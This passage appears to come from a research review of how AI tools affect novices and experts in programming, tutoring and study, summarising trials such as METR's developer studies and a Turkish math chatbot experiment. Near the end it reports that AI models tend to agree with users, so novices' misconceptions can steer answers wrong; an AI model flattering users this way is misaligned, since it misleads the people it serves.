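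The company trials and the GitHub study may not contradict each other. Microsoft's new hires had already passed its interviews, and colleagues reviewed their code before it went into the product. Someone new to GitHub could be a student working alone. Help from reviewers might let a junior employee benefit from suggestions that would lead an unsupervised beginner into mistakes, although none of these studies tested this.

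Trials in which everyone does the same coding task don't settle the question either. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) found that developers with Copilot built a simple web server 55.8% faster, and saw promise in it for people starting software careers. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a more complex task. In that trial, the engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI.

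### When AI slowed down the experts

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial that found that AI made experts slower. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. This let them compare each developer's work with and without AI.

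Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still thought it had saved 20%. They knew the code extremely well but still misjudged the tool. The trial had no novices, so it can't show whether AI would have helped novices on the same projects.

This result is dated because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. Even at the time, METR worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were not useful in general (METR, 2025).

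METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

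Developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people choosier. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are likely too low.

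It had also become harder for some developers to say how long a task had taken, because they ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy.

### With coding agents, novices succeed less often

An agent can read a project's files, change the code, run it and try again when something fails, rather than only suggest the next few lines. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the company's own agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

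Another Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The rating measures expertise in the task, not in programming generally, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules an accounting script must follow and notice when it breaks one.

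The model also judged whether the user had achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation. A session was "troubled" if there was firm evidence of a problem, such as an error or repeated attempts at the same thing. A troubled session was "abandoned" if it then failed without producing any code.

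| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software-related job. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. Having a software job mattered less, with people in those jobs reaching verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

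Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical request from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. This fits the idea that people who understand a problem can safely hand over more of it, but experts might also give Claude bigger jobs.

The gap in success is probably real, but its size is doubtful because the ratings of expertise and success both come from the same transcript. If a user asks Claude to run the tests and they pass, the request makes the user look more expert and the passing tests count as proof of success. A user whom Claude keeps correcting will look like a novice, and a session full of corrections is also more likely to be going badly. Experts may leave more evidence of success, which could explain why they reach verified success about twice as often as novices but have a much smaller lead on partial success.

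Troubled sessions are also hard to compare because experts run into trouble less often, and when they do, the task is worth about twice as much on average. Novices seem to get stuck on routine problems and experts on difficult ones. Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the difference in how often the two groups recover, though harder problems would normally make recovery less likely.

Most importantly, everyone in the data used the AI, so we cannot tell from the figures whether it helped or harmed anyone. Novices succeeded at 15% of these tasks with Claude Code. Suppose they would have succeeded at 2% without it, and more skilled users at 25%. Claude Code would then have raised novices' success rate by 13 points and the others' by 3 to 8, narrowing the gap. But if novices would have succeeded at 20% by asking a colleague instead, Claude Code would have harmed them. Similarly, a novice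 who abandons a session may have wasted an afternoon, or may have tried something they could never have attempted alone.

### Developers learned less about a new library with AI

Professional programmers often have to learn new tools on the job, and an AI that writes the code may let them skip the learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or more.

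Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

In two pilots, 25% to 35% of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

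In the main trial, people who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those who had not averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference is large, about 0.74 SD, and chance alone would rarely produce it. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which could easily be due to chance. It did help people finish. Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

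Judging only the finished code would therefore have favored the group with AI. A before-and-after test would also have missed the loss, because nobody knew Trio at the start.

The largest difference was on questions about finding and fixing errors. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them probably taught people something the quiz tested. If so, AI users may miss the practice they need to catch an AI's mistakes later. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance.

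In the trial, participants without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience. But only four participants, two in each group, had less than four years of experience, which is too few to tell whether AI lowers beginners' scores more than veterans'. The trial provides evidence of harm to people learning an unfamiliar tool, whatever their general skill.

### Asking for explanations seemed to protect learning

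Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
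| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code scored lowest, even though they spent the longest on the tasks. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores. Scores seemed to depend on whether people tried to understand the code.

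These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood similar libraries might ask only about concepts because they didn't need finished code, and they would probably do well on the quiz anyway. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants that do or don't encourage it.

Some participants noticed that they were learning less. The group with AI rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and some said afterward that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Beginners may be worse at noticing, because they have learned fewer libraries than professionals and are less familiar with what it feels like to understand one. *The Widening Gap* (Prather et al., 2024) reported that novice programmers who struggled while using AI tended to overrate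 how well they understood their work.

The trial lasted about an hour, and participants might have studied harder if their jobs had depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less of the user, but their trial did not test agents.

### German apprentices gained without understanding less

A much larger trial found no such loss. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. After everyone had done the same baseline task, the researchers randomly gave some apprentices ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the rest worked without internet access, as they would in their official exams. Each apprentice then did one task from their curriculum and two designed to go beyond it. Immediately after each of these tasks, they answered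 four questions about it without AI.

ChatGPT raised the apprentices' scores on the tasks by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. The gain was 26 to 31 points on the tasks beyond the curriculum. Some of the gain came from apprentices attempting work they would otherwise have left blank, but those who submitted an answer also scored higher with ChatGPT. Apprentices with ChatGPT understood the tasks at least as well as those without it, and understood several of them better.

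The two trials differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. People in Shen and Tamkin's comparison group could search the web, so they had another way to learn what they needed. The apprentices without AI had no internet access, and may have had little to learn from on a task beyond their training. For the apprentices who had it, ChatGPT was an extra source of explanations as well as a way to avoid effort. AI also made apprentices less likely to give up on the task, and those who give up learn little from it.

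The comparison with no internet makes sense for measuring what AI adds to the skills an exam tests, but it is less useful to an employer, whose staff could search the web anyway. The questions also came right after each task, so they didn't measure whether the apprentices would remember the material a month later or get better at similar work.

The apprentices' schooling before their training made no systematic difference to how much they gained. Those whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more, mainly if they rated themselves highly at using AI rather than at understanding how it works. Neither schooling nor self-rated AI literacy measures skill at IT work. An assistant could therefore help apprentices from different schools equally and still widen the gap between people who are good and bad at using AI.

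### Slower progress among ordinary competitors

Other studies of programming education also distinguish task performance from learning. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes a university study in which AI improved task performance but made no significant difference to conceptual understanding compared with traditional resources. The evidence is still thin. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 10 studies on learning to program, with 1,069 participants in total. Only four were experiments, and in three of the 10, students in the AI group could also use AI in the final exam, so their scores partly measure assisted performance.

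Longer records suggest that the link between AI use and learning may depend on skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had made it onto teams for elite contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics or the International Collegiate Programming Contest.

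AI appears to slow the progress of weaker programmers and leave the best unharmed, but the study did not assign anyone to use AI, and its elite users are a selected group. People who had let AI replace their practice would have been less likely to qualify for contests that forbid it, so the elite group may contain mostly people who had used AI in ways that helped them learn. The researchers favor this explanation.

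## Tutoring and study help: higher practice scores, uneven learning

Most participants in the coding trials already had some training, but nearly all students are novices at what they are studying. The finished exercises matter much less than what students learn by doing them, so the most important test is the one they take without the AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such a test with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In the fall of 2023, about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute math sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, the students practiced on their own, and then they took a closed-book exam with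 problems very similar to the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

Researchers randomly assigned what each class could use during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
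|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot (GPT Base) | 42% | 27% |
| Hint version (GPT Tutor) | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The hint version more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

Students misjudged the effects of both tools. Those who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than the others. Those who had used the hint version thought they had done better, although they hadn't.

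The researchers planned to check whether the effects depended on students' grades from the previous year. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 18 points for students with below-median grades and 10 points for those above. On the exam, the weaker half lost about 4 points and the stronger half about 7. The gap between the two groups is clear in practice, but on the exam it could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the plain chatbot harmed students on average, but not that it harmed weaker students more.

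### How the hint version worked

Both tools received the practice problem and an instruction to tutor the student. GPT Base was also instructed to do what the student asked, so it usually gave an answer when a student asked for one.

Math teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to each mistake. One problem asked for the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers' notes gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it. A student should find the slope of the original line (2/3), remember that parallel lines have the same slope, write the equation of the line with that slope through the given point, and simplify it. If a student said the slope was 2, GPT Tutor was supposed to point out that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

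The instructions also required GPT Tutor to ask students for their work so far before helping, start with as little information as possible, and add more only if they were still stuck. It was not allowed to give the full solution. Students who typed only the right answer had to explain it.

Students spent 13% more time with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm, but students who used it still did no better on the exam than students with only notes and a textbook.

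Other trials suggest that AI help can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a math experiment with 274 participants, reported learning gains of 17% with hints written by ChatGPT and about 2% with no help. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a later trial in Taipei high schools in which every student had an AI tutor for a Python course. Matching the difficulty of the problems to each student raised exam scores by 0.15 SD.

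### Did wrong answers or copying cause the loss?

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students might have done worse on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from GPT Base.

Such mistakes could especially harm novices. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describes a study in which ChatGPT lowered math scores most among people with low ability, who could not spot its errors.

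In the Turkish trial, however, GPT Base's errors don't seem to be the main cause. When it tended to use the wrong method on a practice problem, students did much worse on that problem, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did. The researchers conclude that students copied answers without working through them and so missed the practice they needed.

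This is plausible, but the same analysis leaves some doubt. It implies that an error-free GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did, and lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The trial therefore can't establish that an accurate chatbot harms learning, which matters because models in late 2026 rarely get high-school math wrong.

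### Lower scores after ten minutes with an accurate AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested an AI that had the right answers. They recruited 1,222 people in the US for three online experiments. In the first two, people solved problems with fractions, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering wrong.

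| Last three problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved by comparison group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members.

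For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The loss shrank from 16 points to 6, but chance would rarely produce a 6-point difference. This loss, 0.19 SD, is about as large as the one in Turkey, which supports the idea that students can learn less with an AI even when its answers are correct. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. The researchers report the same overall pattern in the third experiment, on reading comprehension.

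These are small tests of learning. Participants got three problems a few minutes after the AI was removed, with no pay for correct answers. Some may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the tool, not because they were less able to do fractions. In the second experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it held only three worked solutions they had already seen. The main results aren't split by baseline skill, so they can't show whether novices lost more.

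### When students learned more with ordinary ChatGPT

Students can also learn more with an unrestricted chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. All had an introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen group could also use AI, and each student in it had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI or notes. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again unaided.

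On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access to AI raised this by 6.7 points, or 0.27 SD. On a longer test a week later, the gain was 5.1 points. This was also 0.27 SD, because scores on that test were less spread out. Both gains are averaged over all the students with access to AI, including the third or so who didn't use it.

Part of the first gain may come from cheating. Students who had been allowed to use AI while studying were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the next test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain on that test. The result a week later is stronger evidence of learning.

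The second essays were also slightly better, mainly in clarity and relevance to the question. Students with AI had spent about as long on the first session as the others, but less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They estimated fairly accurately that AI had raised their score on the later test by 3.8 points, while students without AI thought it would have raised theirs by 25.

People can also learn from seeing good AI-written work. In *Learning Not Cheating*, Lira and colleagues (2025) had people practice writing cover letters, and those who practiced with AI wrote better letters without it a day later. Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.41 SD. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter did about as well as those who practiced with the AI, which suggests that people learned something from the example itself.

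Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.18 SD. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Turkey, while the gains often came from tools that acted as coaches.

The difference in tasks may explain much of the conflict between these results. The Turkish students had already been taught the lesson and needed to practice using it, and ready-made answers took away that practice. The Middlebury students were reading about something new, and an explanation could keep them from misunderstanding it. They also had to study for a fixed period, whereas in ordinary coursework a student can use AI to finish early. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes don't claim that widespread use would raise learning overall.

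### Do better-prepared students gain more?

Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains in the middle of the score distribution. A week later, for example, access to AI made students 12 percentage points more likely to get at least 60% of the questions right, and the effects at other cutoffs were smaller and less certain. These results describe how the distribution of scores changed, so they don't show which students improved.

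When they grouped students by college grades, they found a gain of 0.05 SD for the lowest quarter and 0.19 to 0.29 SD for the other three. When they grouped students by scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, the gain was 0.06 SD for the lowest quarter and up to 0.40 SD for higher quarters. This would widen the gap between weaker and stronger students without harming anyone.

But in a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes had reported that students with low grades gained the most on the immediate test (0.40 SD) and kept almost none of that gain a week later (0.03 SD). They warned that the experiment was too small to detect differences between subgroups. A quarter of the sample is about 53 students, so the estimated effect for a group that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 SD. None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether the weakest students gained a lot, gained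 nothing or lost.

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 318 university students with a wider range of preparation. The students took a short course in a subject new to them, either Python or game theory, and then an exam without AI. A randomly chosen two thirds could use GPT while studying, doing an assignment and reviewing.

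The researchers measured students' preparation by their university's ranking and by a quiz on the background knowledge the course required. They divided each measure into three levels and estimated how much the benefit of AI grew with each step up. In the Python course, it grew by about 1.1 exam points per step on either measure. In game theory, it grew by 0.13 points for university ranking and 0.03 for prior knowledge. Better-prepared students benefited more in all four estimates, but chance could explain each difference. Only 81 students took the Python course, where the difference seems largest.

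In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), Anand and Idan looked for such differences over a longer period of self-study. 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly in engineering, were supposed to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One randomly assigned group had to use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except language models. On the final exam, where everyone could bring one page of notes, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

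Neither grades nor scores on an earlier knowledge test significantly predicted who gained. People who were good at using AI gained the most, meaning those who could write clear requests, check the answers and refine them. Among people who knew little about the subject, those with this skill gained more from ChatGPT than those without it. Anand and Idan write that people with little of this skill had "limited or even negative marginal returns".

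This could be a crossover based on skill with AI instead of skill at the subject, but the evidence is shaky. The paper lists skill with AI among students' self-assessments in one place but says elsewhere that the researchers inferred it from behavior. It also doesn't estimate the effect separately for people with little of this skill, so the possible harm is hard to assess. Twenty people without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with 9 who had it, which could have made the groups less comparable. Because the subject was language models, using ChatGPT also let students observe what they were supposed to learn about.

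The trial also tested ways to help novices who used ChatGPT. A randomly chosen group got a map of the main topics and an order in which to study them. They averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for novices without the map, and their scores varied less. The map seemed to help novices with little AI skill the most. Both results are only weakly significant, but they suggest that beginners may struggle because they don't know what to ask. Another group had to study for an extra hour each day and did no better.

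### AI that advises the teacher

An AI can also help students indirectly, by advising the person who teaches them. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomized trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 school students. During live sessions, the AI suggested ways for tutors to respond to students, such as asking a guiding question. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Students of lower-rated tutors gained the most, at 9 points, so the tool seems to have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger tutors.

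A newer trial found the opposite, that teachers' use of AI harmed learning, most of all among students of weaker teachers. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes the trial, which ran in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who worked on both this study and the Turkish math trial, thinks teachers may have let AI produce homework, notes and lesson plans "with very minimal interaction" instead of improving their own.

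Tutor CoPilot gave suggestions during tutoring sessions, when the tutor could see what the student didn't understand. A worksheet generated the night before lacks that advantage. This may explain why the two trials had different results, but they also differed in country, subject and type of school.

### Who asks for answers

Students can use the same chatbot very differently. Of the Middlebury students who used AI, about half mainly asked it to explain things and about a third had it do the work. The students who had it do the work wrote much better essays at first (+0.54 SD), but a week later, without AI, this advantage was gone (+0.02 SD). The two groups' test scores differed less. A week later, the estimated gain was 0.29 SD for students who had asked for explanations and 0.19 SD for those who had AI do the work, and neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level.

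In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the comparison group. But people who had the AI and never used it solved 89%. Their higher scores can't be due to using the AI, so they were probably more able or motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or motivated, even though all these groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand.

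Better-prepared students seem more likely to use AI in ways that require effort. Yi and colleagues read the chat logs and recorded whether students tried a problem before asking for help, checked the AI's answers, or corrected its mistakes. Students who did these things got higher exam scores than students who copied answers or ignored the AI. In game theory, each step up in prior knowledge made students 16 percentage points more likely to use AI this way.

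To estimate how much of the better-prepared students' lead was linked to these habits, the researchers compared two regressions for the group with AI:

$$\text{share accounted for} = \frac{\beta - \beta'}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the rise in exam score with each step up in preparation, and $\beta'$ is that rise among students who used AI in similar ways. In game theory, students scored 1.21 more exam points for each step up in prior knowledge, or 0.98 more after adjusting for how they used AI, so differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the better-prepared students' lead. Across both courses and both measures of preparation, this share ranged from 14% to 32%.

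The paper's title therefore overstates the result, since habits account for less than a third of the lead. Even that share may not come from how students used AI. Students who can correct the AI's game theory already understand some game theory, and those who try a problem before asking for help would probably do well with a textbook too.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, studied the same question with 132 adults who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. They randomly assigned participants to have no AI, an AI that could reveal one object's position, or an AI that could reveal three. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, and participants lost a fraction of a point when they asked it for help. Everyone also solved puzzles alone before and after.

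In the randomized comparison, people who could get three positions did better than the no-AI group while they had the AI, and about as well afterward. People who could get only one position did no better while they had the AI and somewhat worse afterward, although this average loss is only weakly significant (p = 0.08). The loss was clearer among those who started below the median.

After using the more generous AI, the stronger half of solvers correctly placed 5.19 objects a minute, more than the 4.82 placed by strong solvers who never had AI. The weaker half placed 2.63, fewer than the 3.36 placed by weak solvers who never had AI. The gap between strong and weak solvers was 1.1 objects a minute wider among people who had used the AI. But a rough calculation from the published p-values gives this difference a margin of error of about 2, so it could easily be due to chance.

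Wu and colleagues also compared heavy and light users, but these participants chose how often to ask for help. The researchers matched each user with someone who had never used the AI and had similar early scores. People who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their matches, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. Light users did at least as well as their matches. Matching on early scores can't rule out that heavy users were more tired or less interested, so this doesn't prove that frequent use caused the loss. With the more generous AI, weaker solvers asked for help earlier and more often than stronger ones, so any harm from heavy use would probably affect them more.

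A chatbot's design also affects how students use it. The Turkish math trial assigned students to chatbots at random, so differences in how they used them were an effect of the design. By the fourth session, 36% of students' first messages to the plain chatbot asked for the answer and another 26% just repeated the question. With the hint version, the most common first message, at 24%, was the student's own attempt at an answer.

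## Why AI narrows the gap in some cases and widens it in others

In most of these studies, novices gained more than experts while they had the AI. In the Kenya study, however, the weaker half of participants did worse with it. The table compares the main results.

| Case | Measure of skill | With the AI | Later, without the AI | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Recent performance; months in the job | Weakest gained most; the best kept their output but lost a little quality | Chats stayed shorter during outages; no comparison by skill | Moderate: a large staggered rollout, not randomized |
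| Professional writing | Grade on a first task without AI | Weak writers' grades rose most; strong writers saved time | Not tested | Strong, for one short task |
| Business advice in Kenya | Earlier revenue and profit | Weak half lost; strong half probably gained | Not tested | Strong, though owners reported their own income |
| Patent law | Years of experience | Everyone gained, juniors most | Seniors gained; juniors' average stayed the same | Strong for drafts, weak for juniors working alone (24 people) |
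| Coding | Tenure, job level or time on GitHub | Newer staff seem to gain more in companies; only senior developers clearly gain in public code | People learning a new library scored lower; too few beginners to compare | Mixed: randomized company trials, observational GitHub data, a learning trial with 52 people |
| School math in Turkey | Last year's grades | Weaker students gained most | Scores fell after using the plain chatbot; no clear difference by grades | Strong for the average, weak for the comparison by grades |

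Five explanations could account for these differences, and more than one may be right.

### The AI supplies what novices lack

If an assistant can do competent work by itself, people who would have done badly gain a lot from using it, and people who were already competent gain little. The gap should therefore narrow when the AI is better than the novices but not much better than the experts.

Customer support, writing, patent drafting and math practice all fit this explanation. The writing trial fits best, because people who handed in ChatGPT's text got similar grades whatever their skill. Cruces and colleagues explain their results in Argentina the same way. They think AI helps people structure a problem and organize and write an answer, which are bigger obstacles for some people than for others. They expect the narrowing to weaken or reverse on tasks that depend more on coordinating with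 other people.

The results from Kenya contradict this explanation. Weak and strong businesses got similar advice, so if it were correct, the weak ones should have gained more. The explanation also doesn't explain why anyone would end up worse off.

### A better AI can narrow the gap and then widen it

A gap that narrows today may not keep narrowing. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, present an economic model in which inequality often falls and then rises as the technology improves. Each worker has a separate skill for each task in a job, and hands a task to the AI only if the AI is better at it. In the simplest version, the job has two tasks and the AI can do one of them:

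$$\text{output} = \sqrt{\max(\text{own skill at task 1},\ \text{AI's skill at task 1}) \times \text{own skill at task 2}}$$

Suppose the tasks are drafting and judgment. A novice has a skill of 4 at both and an expert has 9 at both, so without AI the novice's work scores 4 and the expert's scores 9. The AI can only draft.

| AI's drafting skill | Novice's output | Expert's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
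| 4 or less | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

Only the novice benefits until the AI drafts as well as the expert. After that, both use it, and each improvement adds more to the expert's output than to the novice's because the expert has better judgment. In the last row, the gap is wider than it was without AI, although both people produce more.

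Benzell and Myers define inequality as the difference in output, and the result depends on that choice. The ratio of the expert's output to the novice's falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there however good the AI gets.

The result also depends on the same people being good at both tasks. Suppose instead that the stronger worker is at level 16 in drafting and 4 in judgment (output 8), while the weaker worker is at 4 and 9 (output 6). An AI that drafts at level 16 raises the weaker worker's output to 12, while the stronger worker's stays at 8. An AI that judges at level 9 raises the stronger worker's output to 12 and leaves the weaker worker's at 6, which widens the gap from 2 to 6.

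In an earlier version of the paper, Benzell and Myers (2025) studied how such skills are related among 1,618 US workers. Math and verbal SAT scores had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. But if a company hires people of similar overall ability, those who are better at one skill may be worse at the other, so a trial inside one company could have a different result from one in the general population.

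They also list ten experiments on AI and inequality. AI narrowed the gap in seven, including studies of ad copywriting and taxi driving, and widened it in three, which covered investment analysis, debating and the Kenyan businesses. They suggest that most of the tools were better than the worst workers but not yet better than the best. If so, some of the narrowed gaps could widen again as the tools improve.

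In the model, AI never harms workers, because they know how good it is and never use it when they would do better alone. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this conflicts with the results from Kenya and from the consulting trial. If workers can misjudge the AI, the same arithmetic allows for harm. If the AI has a skill of 9 at drafting but only 1 at judgment, a novice who trusts it with both tasks produces 3, less than the 4 they would have produced alone.

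### The user has to choose and check

The same AI output can help one user and hurt another when users have to decide which parts to use. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call the expertise and effort this takes the "judgement burden". The burden is heavy when the AI's quality varies and users must check the output themselves. The gap between skilled users and novices should then widen, because novices have the least knowledge to check with. If someone else checks the output first, novices should gain most.

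The Kenyan result fits this well, since the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice. Dang and Nguyen tested the other part of the prediction in a first-year economics course at a UK university. For half of the course, students got AI-generated podcasts, FAQs and study guides that a named teaching assistant had checked. The researchers compared exam marks for that half with marks for the other half and from the previous year. The checked materials were associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of it came from the bottom fifth of the distribution.

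This is what the explanation predicts, but no students got unchecked materials for comparison. Extra study guides might help weak students whether or not anyone has checked them. Students may also have spent more of their revision time on the half of the course that had the new materials.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) argues more broadly that AI narrows gaps on routine tasks and widens them on complex ones. On a routine task, such as writing a standard email, the AI already produces a nearly right answer. On a complex one, such as planning a legal strategy, someone has to define the problem, judge the output and refine it, and expertise helps at each step. The paper adds that AI models tend to agree with their users. An expert's corrections therefore improve the answer, while a novice's misconceptions can make it worse.

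The evidence for the second half of this account is thin. It consists of earlier studies and informal observations of about 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and An describes those observations as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. The consulting trial's published results also don't establish An's claim that less-skilled consultants in the trial were more likely to be misled.

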